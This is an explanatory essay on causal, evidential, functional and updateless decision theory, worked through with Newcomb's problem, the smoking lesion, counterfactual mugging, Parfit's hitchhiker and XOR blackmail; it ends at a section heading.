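# Are functional and updateless decision theory correct, and how confident can anyone be?

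## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the problems that divide them

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are proposals for how a rational agent should choose. A small group of researchers, most of them outside universities, developed both to replace causal and evidential decision theory, the two theories that academic philosophers usually defend. Both proposals grew out of a dispute over a handful of thought experiments, the oldest of which was published in 1969. Whether either proposal is correct, and how confident anyone can be about that, remain open questions.

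### Expected utility and the word "if"

Decision theory asks which option an agent should take, given what the agent believes and what it wants. Beliefs enter as probabilities. Wants enter as utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent values each way things could turn out. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability. For an act A, and a list of states S of which exactly one holds:

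EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Under all the theories discussed here, an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in how they interpret the "if" in "what would happen if I took this option?"

The formula has to include some dependence of states on acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows with an example. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not he studies, when studying makes it more likely.

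The most convenient repair uses ordinary conditional probability. P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts this in place of the "if":

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

An agent who follows EDT chooses the act whose expected outcome is best given that she does it. This works well for the student. But conditional probabilities reflect all evidence, including evidence that doesn't involve influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

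Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only influence: choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Robert Stalnaker suggested the best-known formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional sentence:

U(A) = Σ P(if the agent did A, S would hold) × U(A and S)

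CDT's verdicts therefore depend on how we judge such conditionals. As Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the usual method is to imagine a world that matches the real one until the act, or until shortly before it, and then diverges just enough for the agent to do A. The past stays the same, so whatever the act does not causally affect keeps the probability it already had. Lewis and Brian Skyrms formulated CDT without these conditionals, by separating what the agent can influence from what the agent cannot, and their versions give the same verdicts in the cases below.

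The difference between EDT and CDT doesn't matter most of the time. They assign an act the same value if it correlates only with things it causes.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper introduced a case in which the two formulas disagree, which he named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

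| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat each dollar as one unit of utility. For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. CDT starts from the fact that the agent's choice cannot change what happened yesterday. Let p be her probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by exactly $1,000 for every value of p.

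The predictor need not be anything like 99% accurate for the theories to split. Suppose that it is right with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT favours one box when

$1,000,000 × q > $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q

which simplifies to q > 0.5005. Any accuracy above 50.05% will do, because the sum at risk in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum on view. Somebody who finds perfect or near-perfect prediction too fanciful to bother with has not escaped the problem.

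The case for taking both boxes is simple and hard to refute. Whatever the opaque box contains, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Decision theorists say that taking both dominates, meaning that it does better in every state. Nozick's paper also contains an early form of a related argument, which Kment spells out. If the agent could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. She knows this in advance, so, the argument goes, being unable to see inside gives her no reason to choose differently.

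One objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice. In their view, an agent who takes one box is in a good situation but needlessly leaves $1,000 behind, while an agent who takes both gets as much as possible from a bad situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a causal theorist can accept that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, if there is time before the prediction, even though the act itself is irrational. Causal theorists would take both boxes even if the predictor were perfect, because someone who takes one box, though certain to get a million, would still have got $1,000 more by taking both.

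That "would" is the causal theorist's conditional, which holds the past fixed, so the reply will persuade only people who already think it is the right conditional to choose by. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who favours taking one box, tries to weaken its appeal with a thought experiment from Gary Drescher. Suppose the agent may first play the game with toy money as often as she likes. The million is there whenever she takes one box and missing whenever she takes both, even if she feints, changes her mind at the last moment or picks at random. Carlsmith expects that by the time she plays for real money, she will feel that she knows what each choice leads to. He admits that this does not refute the two-boxer's argument, since on every round she could have had an extra $1,000 in the causal sense of "could". The thought experiment still works as a reminder of what she should expect to receive.

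### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem seems to favor EDT for anyone who wants the million, but the standard case against EDT is a problem about smoking. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives a version with numbers. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot observe the lesion or do anything about it.

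CDT recommends smoking, which nearly everyone finds sensible, because smoking adds $1,000 without affecting her chance of cancer. Under EDT, smoking is evidence of the lesion and so of cancer. With these stakes, an agent who follows EDT will refrain if the probability of cancer given smoking exceeds the probability given abstinence by more than a tenth of a percentage point. She gives up a pleasure to get better news about a lesion she already has or lacks.

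Defenders of EDT can reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells worked out in the 1980s. The lesion presumably affects behaviour by causing a desire to smoke. An agent who notices this urge (the "tickle") already has whatever evidence it provides that she has the lesion. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. Once she takes the urge into account, her choice provides no further evidence about the lesion, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and EDT recommends smoking after all.

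The reply assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires. Lewis and others objected that some agents do not, and that a theory of rational choice should give them good advice too. In Carlsmith's version of the case, the lesion works by changing how much the agent values smoking, and she acts on her values without having access to them. She therefore has no tickle to notice, and he thinks EDT then gives the wrong answer.

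The defence also has an unwelcome consequence for those who favour EDT because it gets the million in Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires are plausibly the common cause of her choice and of the prediction. If she knows them, she learns nothing new about the prediction from her choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as Eells himself concluded.

Carlsmith also applies his toy-money test to the lesion case, imagining an agent who is born into this world again and again and decides each time not to smoke. If the correlation really held through a million such lives, she would be born without the lesion nearly every time, however common it was in the population. Her choice would then seem to control whether she had it, and refraining would look less foolish. But the correlation would probably break down once people chose freely in this way. The lesion case may therefore be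 persuasive partly because it relies on a correlation that holds only while nobody tries to exploit it, though Carlsmith expects the same of some versions of Newcomb's problem.

### Deterministic twins

The case Carlsmith finds most convincing against CDT involves no predictor. The agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money for itself and cares nothing for its copies. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and give both programs exactly the same inputs, so that each sees the same room, whiteboard and two buttons. One button sends $1,000,000 to the other program, and the second gives $1,000 to the program that presses it.

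This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory example in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The payoff table matches that of Newcomb's problem, with "the copy cooperates" in place of "the predictor expected one box". Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem". CDT recommends defection. The copy is too far away for any signal to arrive in time, so the agent treats the copy's choice as given, and defecting brings an extra $1,000 either way.

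Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake. Two runs of the same deterministic program on the same inputs must give the same result. If the agent wants some words to appear on the copy's distant whiteboard, it need only write them on its own. It could not make the two whiteboards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so. So two of the four entries in the table, those in which one program cooperates and the other defects, cannot occur, which leaves $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

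He also objects to how CDT calculates expected value. If the agent starts out 99% sure that its copy will defect, CDT values cooperation at $10,000 and defection at $11,000. But an agent that knows the set-up should expect $1 million if it cooperates, so CDT is comparing the options using a figure the agent has no reason to believe.

Leslie (1991) had argued similarly about a person with an exact double in the other half of the universe. He wrote that by throwing a stone here, the person makes certain that the double throws one there. He called this relation "quasi-causing", and conceded that it is not true causation but insisted that it guarantees results just as well.

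The causal theorist can accept all of these facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls cooperation between psychological twins "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that one twin's cooperation is a sign that the other cooperates but does not cause the other to do so. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends the same view of prisoner's dilemmas in general. Both players would be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, and outcomes that an agent cannot bring about are irrelevant to what the agent should do. Each player does as well as it can by defecting.

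Schwarz was not writing about deterministic copies, and his principle is awkward to apply to them because Carlsmith also wants to ignore outcomes that are out of reach. Carlsmith thinks these are the outcomes in which the programs choose differently, while the causal theorist thinks that the agent cannot reach an outcome by way of the other program's choice. Each accuses the other of considering outcomes the agent cannot reach. Determinism strengthens Carlsmith's accusation, since it makes the mixed outcomes logically impossible. But it does not refute someone who has always understood "what would happen if I defected" as a question about a world in which everything beyond the agent's causal reach stays the same.

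Some people have tried to keep CDT and still get the million in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether she is real or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. Carlsmith calculates the expected values for an agent who gives each possibility a probability of one half, cares only about what the real agent receives, and is 99% confident that both versions will take one box. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking two is worth $495,505. This approach fails when each version cares only about itself, as the programs in the twins case do, because each then wants its own $1,000 whichever of the two it is.

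Arif Ahmed gives a related example without a twin. In Kment's version, the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must raise her arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that she would keep it down.

| | Yesterday made "arm down" inevitable | Yesterday did not |
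|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

She loses $1 if she raises her arm, because the proposition is then false, and wins $1 if she keeps it down, because the proposition is then true. But she cannot affect yesterday, so CDT holds the probability of the proposition constant, and raising her arm then has an expected payoff $9 higher, whatever that probability is. An agent who follows CDT therefore loses $1 when she could have won $1, and she knows beforehand that she will. Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is the wrong choice even though he does not favor EDT, which makes the example harder to dismiss as just another one-boxer's intuition.

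Carlsmith concludes that CDT is wrong but is much less sure what is right. He leans weakly towards EDT over CDT, at least in theory, because EDT always uses the payoffs that the agent should expect. But he thinks EDT fails badly in a blackmail case, where its followers pay for good news about whether damage has happened, even though that is already settled. He also suspects that any attractive successor will be unclear in its own ways.

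### Why there was room for other theories

More than half a century after Nozick's paper, philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the matter. This is because the theories mostly agree about those decisions. They disagree about unfamiliar ones, and each theory has at least one such case in which following it appears to forfeit a benefit.

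Yudkowsky and Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this as a sign that the choice between causal and evidential decision theory was a false one. The agent who wins the most money takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each case some background process has already settled whether the agent gets the million, and the agent chooses only whether to accept a sure $1,000.

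Yudkowsky answered by imagining a follower of CDT who is offered two binding commitments. She would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would have no effect on the lesion. So by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ in some way that matters to a decision. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that EDT lets spurious correlations influence the choice, while CDT dismisses as spurious some correlations that should influence it. A committed causal theorist would reject the claim about CDT.

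Academic philosophers have also looked for a middle position between CDT and EDT. In Kment's hybrid proposal, the agent evaluates her options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. FDT and UDT depart further from the older theories. Under FDT, the agent treats herself as choosing the output of her decision function wherever that function is computed, rather than a single physical act. Under UDT, she follows the policy that looked best given her starting beliefs.

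## How functional and updateless decision theory choose

UDT is the older theory and came out of discussions on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle there that March, and in August Wei Dai described UDT, which could handle it. Eight years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT, which modifies CDT and gives much the same advice as UDT.

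### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), involves a predictor named Omega, which never lies and reliably foresees what people will do. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It tells the agent that the coin landed tails, asks her for $100, and says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of this arrangement until now and will never meet Omega again.

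Before the toss, an agent who would pay on tails can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

while an agent who would refuse can expect nothing. Paying is therefore much the better plan ex ante, that is, judged from before she learns which situation she is in. But the coin has now landed tails, and paying gets her nothing. Nesov even stipulates that the toss was deterministic, so that nobody can justify paying by imagining a parallel quantum world in which another version of her collects the $10,000.

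LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. According to CDT, paying only causes a loss. According to EDT, an agent who already knows that the coin landed tails learns nothing from paying except that she is $100 poorer. Yet followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this conflict over time dynamic inconsistency. Nesov points out that, with some warning, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused Omega. Without warning, she can rely only on her own way of making decisions.

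A symmetrical version of the puzzle has no losing side, so it avoids the objection that the agent who pays is just honouring a bet she never made and has already lost. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who pays in both cases ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands. An agent who refuses in both cases gets nothing, although she is right each time that paying would not have caused Omega to give her anything.

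One reader of Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and that it will be No-mega with probability p. Being someone who pays is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better plan only if p is below about 0.33. Paying may still be right in Nesov's case, but the recommendation depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and a defender of paying has to explain why that prior should favour Omega.

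### Dai's first version

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, which encodes all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Telling it to "run S" doesn't settle which Y to return, because the question is what S should be.

Dai notes that if S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and so does any program that calls a different routine that always gives the same output as S. Dai then treats the physical universe as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent's body runs S to act, and a good predictor runs S, or something equivalent, to forecast. An agent choosing an output has to consider what happens in both places.

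The agent may not know which universe it is in, so it keeps a list of possible world programs and a utility function over the ways in which they might run. It also needs some method for estimating what would follow from each output, since no real agent can trace every consequence. Dai calls this method a "mathematical intuition". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the calculation out exactly:

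EU(Y on input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one complete way for all the world programs to run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to their running that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The algorithm calculates this sum for every possible output and returns the output with the highest total. Dai did not explain how the mathematical intuition works, and he described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

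Dai applied the theory to counterfactual mugging. Give the agent $100 to start with, and suppose that Omega predicts perfectly:

| Output on the input "tails" | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as before. An ordinary agent who learned that the coin had landed tails would update, reducing the probability of heads to zero. Dai's algorithm does not update. It keeps the heads column's weight at one half even after the input "tails" arrives, because its output on that input affects what Omega does if the coin lands heads. Omega does not have to predict perfectly, since paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point.

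An agent that never updates can still learn, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw an algorithm receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its aim is to maximise its average score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. The algorithm receives the input "red" only in orderings that begin with a red ball, so its output on that input affects its score only in those orderings. The second ball is also red in four ninths of them, so an output of 4/9 gives the best average score. Updating gives the same answer.

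UDT can therefore disagree with ordinary updating only when the agent's output for a given input also matters in worlds where the agent doesn't receive that input, usually because someone in those worlds has predicted the output.

### From outputs to policies

In February 2010 Dai described a problem that his first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1, did not reliably solve. Omega makes two copies of an agent, numbers them 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

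Under UDT 1, copy 1 has to estimate what its own output implies about copy 2, which receives a different input. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose the same option, A and B both look worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose the opposite option, A and B look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then both get nothing.

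Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first and compare whole policies, rules that assign an output to every input it might receive. There are four in this case:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 are tied for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say in favour of policy 3. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing the policy, and then does what the policy assigns to that number. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

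In McAllister's notation, the new formula is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy. The input X no longer appears in it. The agent can find the best policy once, before it has observed anything, and just look up the right output from then on.

UDT 1 could also succeed here if its mathematical intuition happened to make suitable, asymmetrical guesses about the two copies, but the theory doesn't ensure this. UDT 1.1 succeeds without such luck, but relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently and choose the same option.

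### The functional decision theory formula

Yudkowsky and Soares start from CDT's picture of choice. They use a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which an agent represents her situation as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she sets the node for her act to the value she is considering, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. Pearl writes this operation as "do". The three theories then look quite similar:

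- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and x is what the agent has observed. In the last line, P stands for her probabilities and G for her graph. The node FDT(P, G, x) in that graph represents the output of her own decision function given P, G and x, so her model includes a node for the calculation she is carrying out. This is harmless because she can include a node for the result before she knows the result.

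FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, an agent who follows FDT intervenes on the output of her decision function, whereas an agent who follows CDT intervenes on her physical act. Second, when the FDT agent sees x, she keeps the possibilities in which she would have seen something else. She uses x to select the node she intervenes on, which is the one for "my function's output given x".

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision function affects her payoff along two paths:

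- decision function → act → payoff
- decision function → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

A follower of CDT intervenes at "act", so only the first path changes. A follower of FDT intervenes at "decision function", and both change.

The arrow from the function to the prediction represents subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems depend on each other subjunctively when they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither has influenced the other. The dependence is weaker, but still present, if one calculator is unreliable. Two calculators that are both pink don't depend on each other in this way for their color, since painting one green would leave the other pink. Ordinary causal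 dependence is a special case. If a clerk writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on its output both causally and subjunctively.

This requires the agent to imagine her decision function giving an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of conditionals about such impossible cases, which philosophers call counterpossibles. In their examples, they give the agent the correct graph.

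### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion under FDT

In Newcomb's problem, the million is there with probability 0.99 if the agent sets her function's output to "one box", and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". The expected values are therefore the same as under EDT, and she takes one box. But she calculates them from her belief that the prediction depends on her function's output, not just from a correlation.

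An obvious objection is that such an agent will know she is going to take one box, so she will be 99% sure that the million is there and should take the extra $1,000 too. But when she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She can reason this way without believing that her choice affects the past, because she is only declining to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same.

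In the smoking lesion problem, the graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Consider an agent who has the lesion but cannot tell that she does. Let p be her probability of having it, and let q be her probability that she would smoke if she did not. With the payoffs from the original problem, the two options are worth

- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
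- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, because p is her probability that the output she is choosing controls her body. So FDT recommends both smoking and taking one box, the combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose.

This counts less against EDT than it first appears to. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They point out that if everyone in the agent's population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The problem therefore requires her to hold false beliefs about people like herself, or to live among people who decide differently without realising it. They consider other cases better evidence against EDT.

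### Parfit's hitchhiker

The clearest support for FDT comes from cases where CDT and EDT both do badly. One comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

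Under CDT, she should not pay, because she is already safe and paying would achieve nothing. Under EDT, she should not pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. While she is still in the desert, an agent who follows either theory and foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver will almost certainly notice and leave her there.

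An agent who follows FDT chooses her function's output for the situation "I am in the city", and the driver's judgement in the desert depends on that output. Assume that the driver is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. The expected losses are then

- Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

so she pays. She does so even though she can see that she has been rescued, because a world in which her function outputs "refuse" is one in which she would probably not have reached the city.

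Supporters fault CDT and EDT for leaving an agent wishing she could stop following them. In the desert, a follower of either theory would gladly sign a binding contract to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if she ought to want her later self to pay, it is odd to call paying irrational when the time comes. An agent who follows FDT needs no contract, because she acts as she would have committed herself to act. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, are willing to accept this kind of inconsistency over time. They can say that the agent's reason to bind herself in the desert is gone by the time she reaches the city. Supporters also object that followers of CDT and EDT end up with less, though it is disputed whether that shows a theory is incorrect.

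The same structure appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw both boxes full. She sees that both are full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since she knows she will get $1,001,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If she always takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty, a policy of leaving it when both are full is worth $990,010 on average, and taking it is worth $11,000.

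Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this inconsistency comes from how the problems are presented, since one story makes death in the desert vivid while the other emphasizes the money left in a box. They also note that the hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. But if gratitude explains why paying the driver seems right, the hitchhiker problem supports FDT less than it appears to. The transparent boxes are a purer test because they raise no question of gratitude, and FDT's recommendation is much less popular there.

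### XOR blackmail

The case against EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to the smoking lesion is XOR blackmail, which they credit to Soares and Benja Fallenstein. "XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both". An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these is the case:

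- the house has no termites, and she will pay
- the house has termites, and she will not pay

She receives the letter, which explains all this. Given that she has it, paying means that the house is free of termites, and refusing means that it is infested. Under EDT she therefore pays, because losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000.

Under CDT she refuses, because the termites are either there or not and her payment cannot affect them. She also refuses under FDT. Her function's output affects whether she gets the letter, but it has no effect on the termites. If there is a 10% chance of termites, an agent who would pay loses on average

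0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

and one who would refuse loses $100,000. Paying costs $900 on average and never saves a house.

A follower of EDT can therefore lose money repeatedly to anyone who can predict her and is willing to write such letters. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly. A defender of EDT can reply that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Supporters of FDT think this is the wrong comparison, because the letter reaches only payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. They compare people before anyone receives a letter. A reader who accepts that comparison here will find it harder to reject in the hitchhiker case, where it also counts against CDT.

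In XOR blackmail, followers of CDT end up with exactly as much money as followers of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares object only to how CDT's followers reason. A follower of CDT who has termites believes that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites. But the letter would then have been false, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor never errs.

Another blackmail case by Soares and Fallenstein counts against both CDT and EDT. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so he starts the program only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay once the program was running, which makes them worth blackmailing. A follower of FDT would refuse, so a perfect predictor would not blackmail her. If the blackmailer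 sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, refusing is still the better policy as long as this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a follower of FDT who is blackmailed by mistake should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter.

### Two separate ingredients

FDT combines a view about dependence with a view about observations, and an agent could accept either without the other. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two views by adding nodes to Pearl's graphs in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for the mechanism that determines how the variable behaves. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which in their examples amounts to her policy.

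Their first axis concerns how an agent calculates expected utility. An evidential theory conditions on her choice. A causal theory intervenes on it in a model of physical causes. A functional theory also intervenes, but in a model whose arrows include logical dependence. The second axis concerns observations. An updateful theory evaluates an act given what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory evaluates her decision rule and does not condition on the observation. The axes yield six theories:

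| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | act, given the observation | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | act, given the observation | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | act, given the observation | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | decision rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
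| Updateless CDT | decision rule | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | decision rule | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the column for the transparent boxes, the theories' recommendations depend on whether they are updateless. Whether the agent believes in logical dependence makes no difference. Even updateless CDT recommends taking one box, because the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's decision rule, so the rule physically causes the prediction. The hitchhiker problem has the same structure, so updatelessness also gets the agent out of the desert.

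In the twin case, by contrast, choosing a policy is not enough to make the agent cooperate. Physically altering one of the two programs doesn't change the other, so updateless CDT still recommends defection. She cooperates only if she thinks of changing what the code does wherever it runs, or treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues stress that even in the transparent case, the agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what she sees.

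MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT. It requires no theory of logical causation, and it seems to them to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. XOR blackmail shows how it could substitute for FDT. If an agent learns, before any letter arrives, that she is the kind of person who pays, she learns nothing about termites. She learns only that she will sometimes lose $1,000, so updateless EDT recommends refusing. If they are right, much of the case for FDT is a case for being updateless, and someone could accept it without accepting a theory of logical causation, FDT's most obscure component.

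### Where FDT and UDT differ

On this classification, FDT and UDT are nearly the same. Both are updateless, and both concern an algorithm's output wherever that algorithm occurs in the world. MacDermott and colleagues find them hard to compare because neither has a complete formal definition, but think both are meant to capture the same kind of dependence. The written descriptions of the two theories still differ.

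The clearest difference between these theories is what the agent selects. Under the published FDT formula, as under UDT 1, she selects an act for the observation she has made, while under UDT 1.1 she selects a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but left it out for simplicity because they think the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems. Dai's puzzle about the numbered copies is one such problem. Under the published formula, copy 1 intervenes on its function's output for the input "1" and needs a further assumption about the output for the input "2".

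The theories also estimate consequences differently. A follower of FDT intervenes on a graph that has to be supplied in advance, while a follower of UDT consults a mathematical intuition that assigns probabilities by some unspecified method. MacDermott and colleagues say Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to classify it with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. Some supporters of FDT hope to replace the graph with a way of conditioning on logical facts, which would produce an evidential version of FDT.

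A less obvious difference is which probabilities the agent uses. UDT 1.1 uses her prior from before she observed anything, while FDT's formula takes P as given. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging, and what their formula recommends there depends on P. If P still gives heads a probability of one half, the agent should pay. If she has already updated P on tails, the $10,000 no longer affects the calculation and she should refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she responds to observations by switching nodes, not by conditioning, which suggests that P stays at one half within a single problem. This doesn't settle what she should do about things she learned years earlier.

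Each name therefore covers several theories. "UDT" can mean version 1 or version 1.1, though LessWrong's article defines it as choosing the best policy according to the agent's prior beliefs, which fits only version 1.1. "FDT" can mean the published formula, the policy version its authors prefer, or the reconstruction by MacDermott and colleagues, which also selects policies. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory is closely related, but its answer to counterfactual mugging is apparently undefined, according to LessWrong Wiki. Academic philosophers, including David Gauthier in 1994 and Christopher Meacham in 2010, had also worked on choosing policies. An objection to one of these theories may not apply to the others. For example, the puzzle of the numbered copies is a problem for UDT 1 and the published FDT formula, but not for UDT 1.1.

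## What it would mean for a decision theory to be correct

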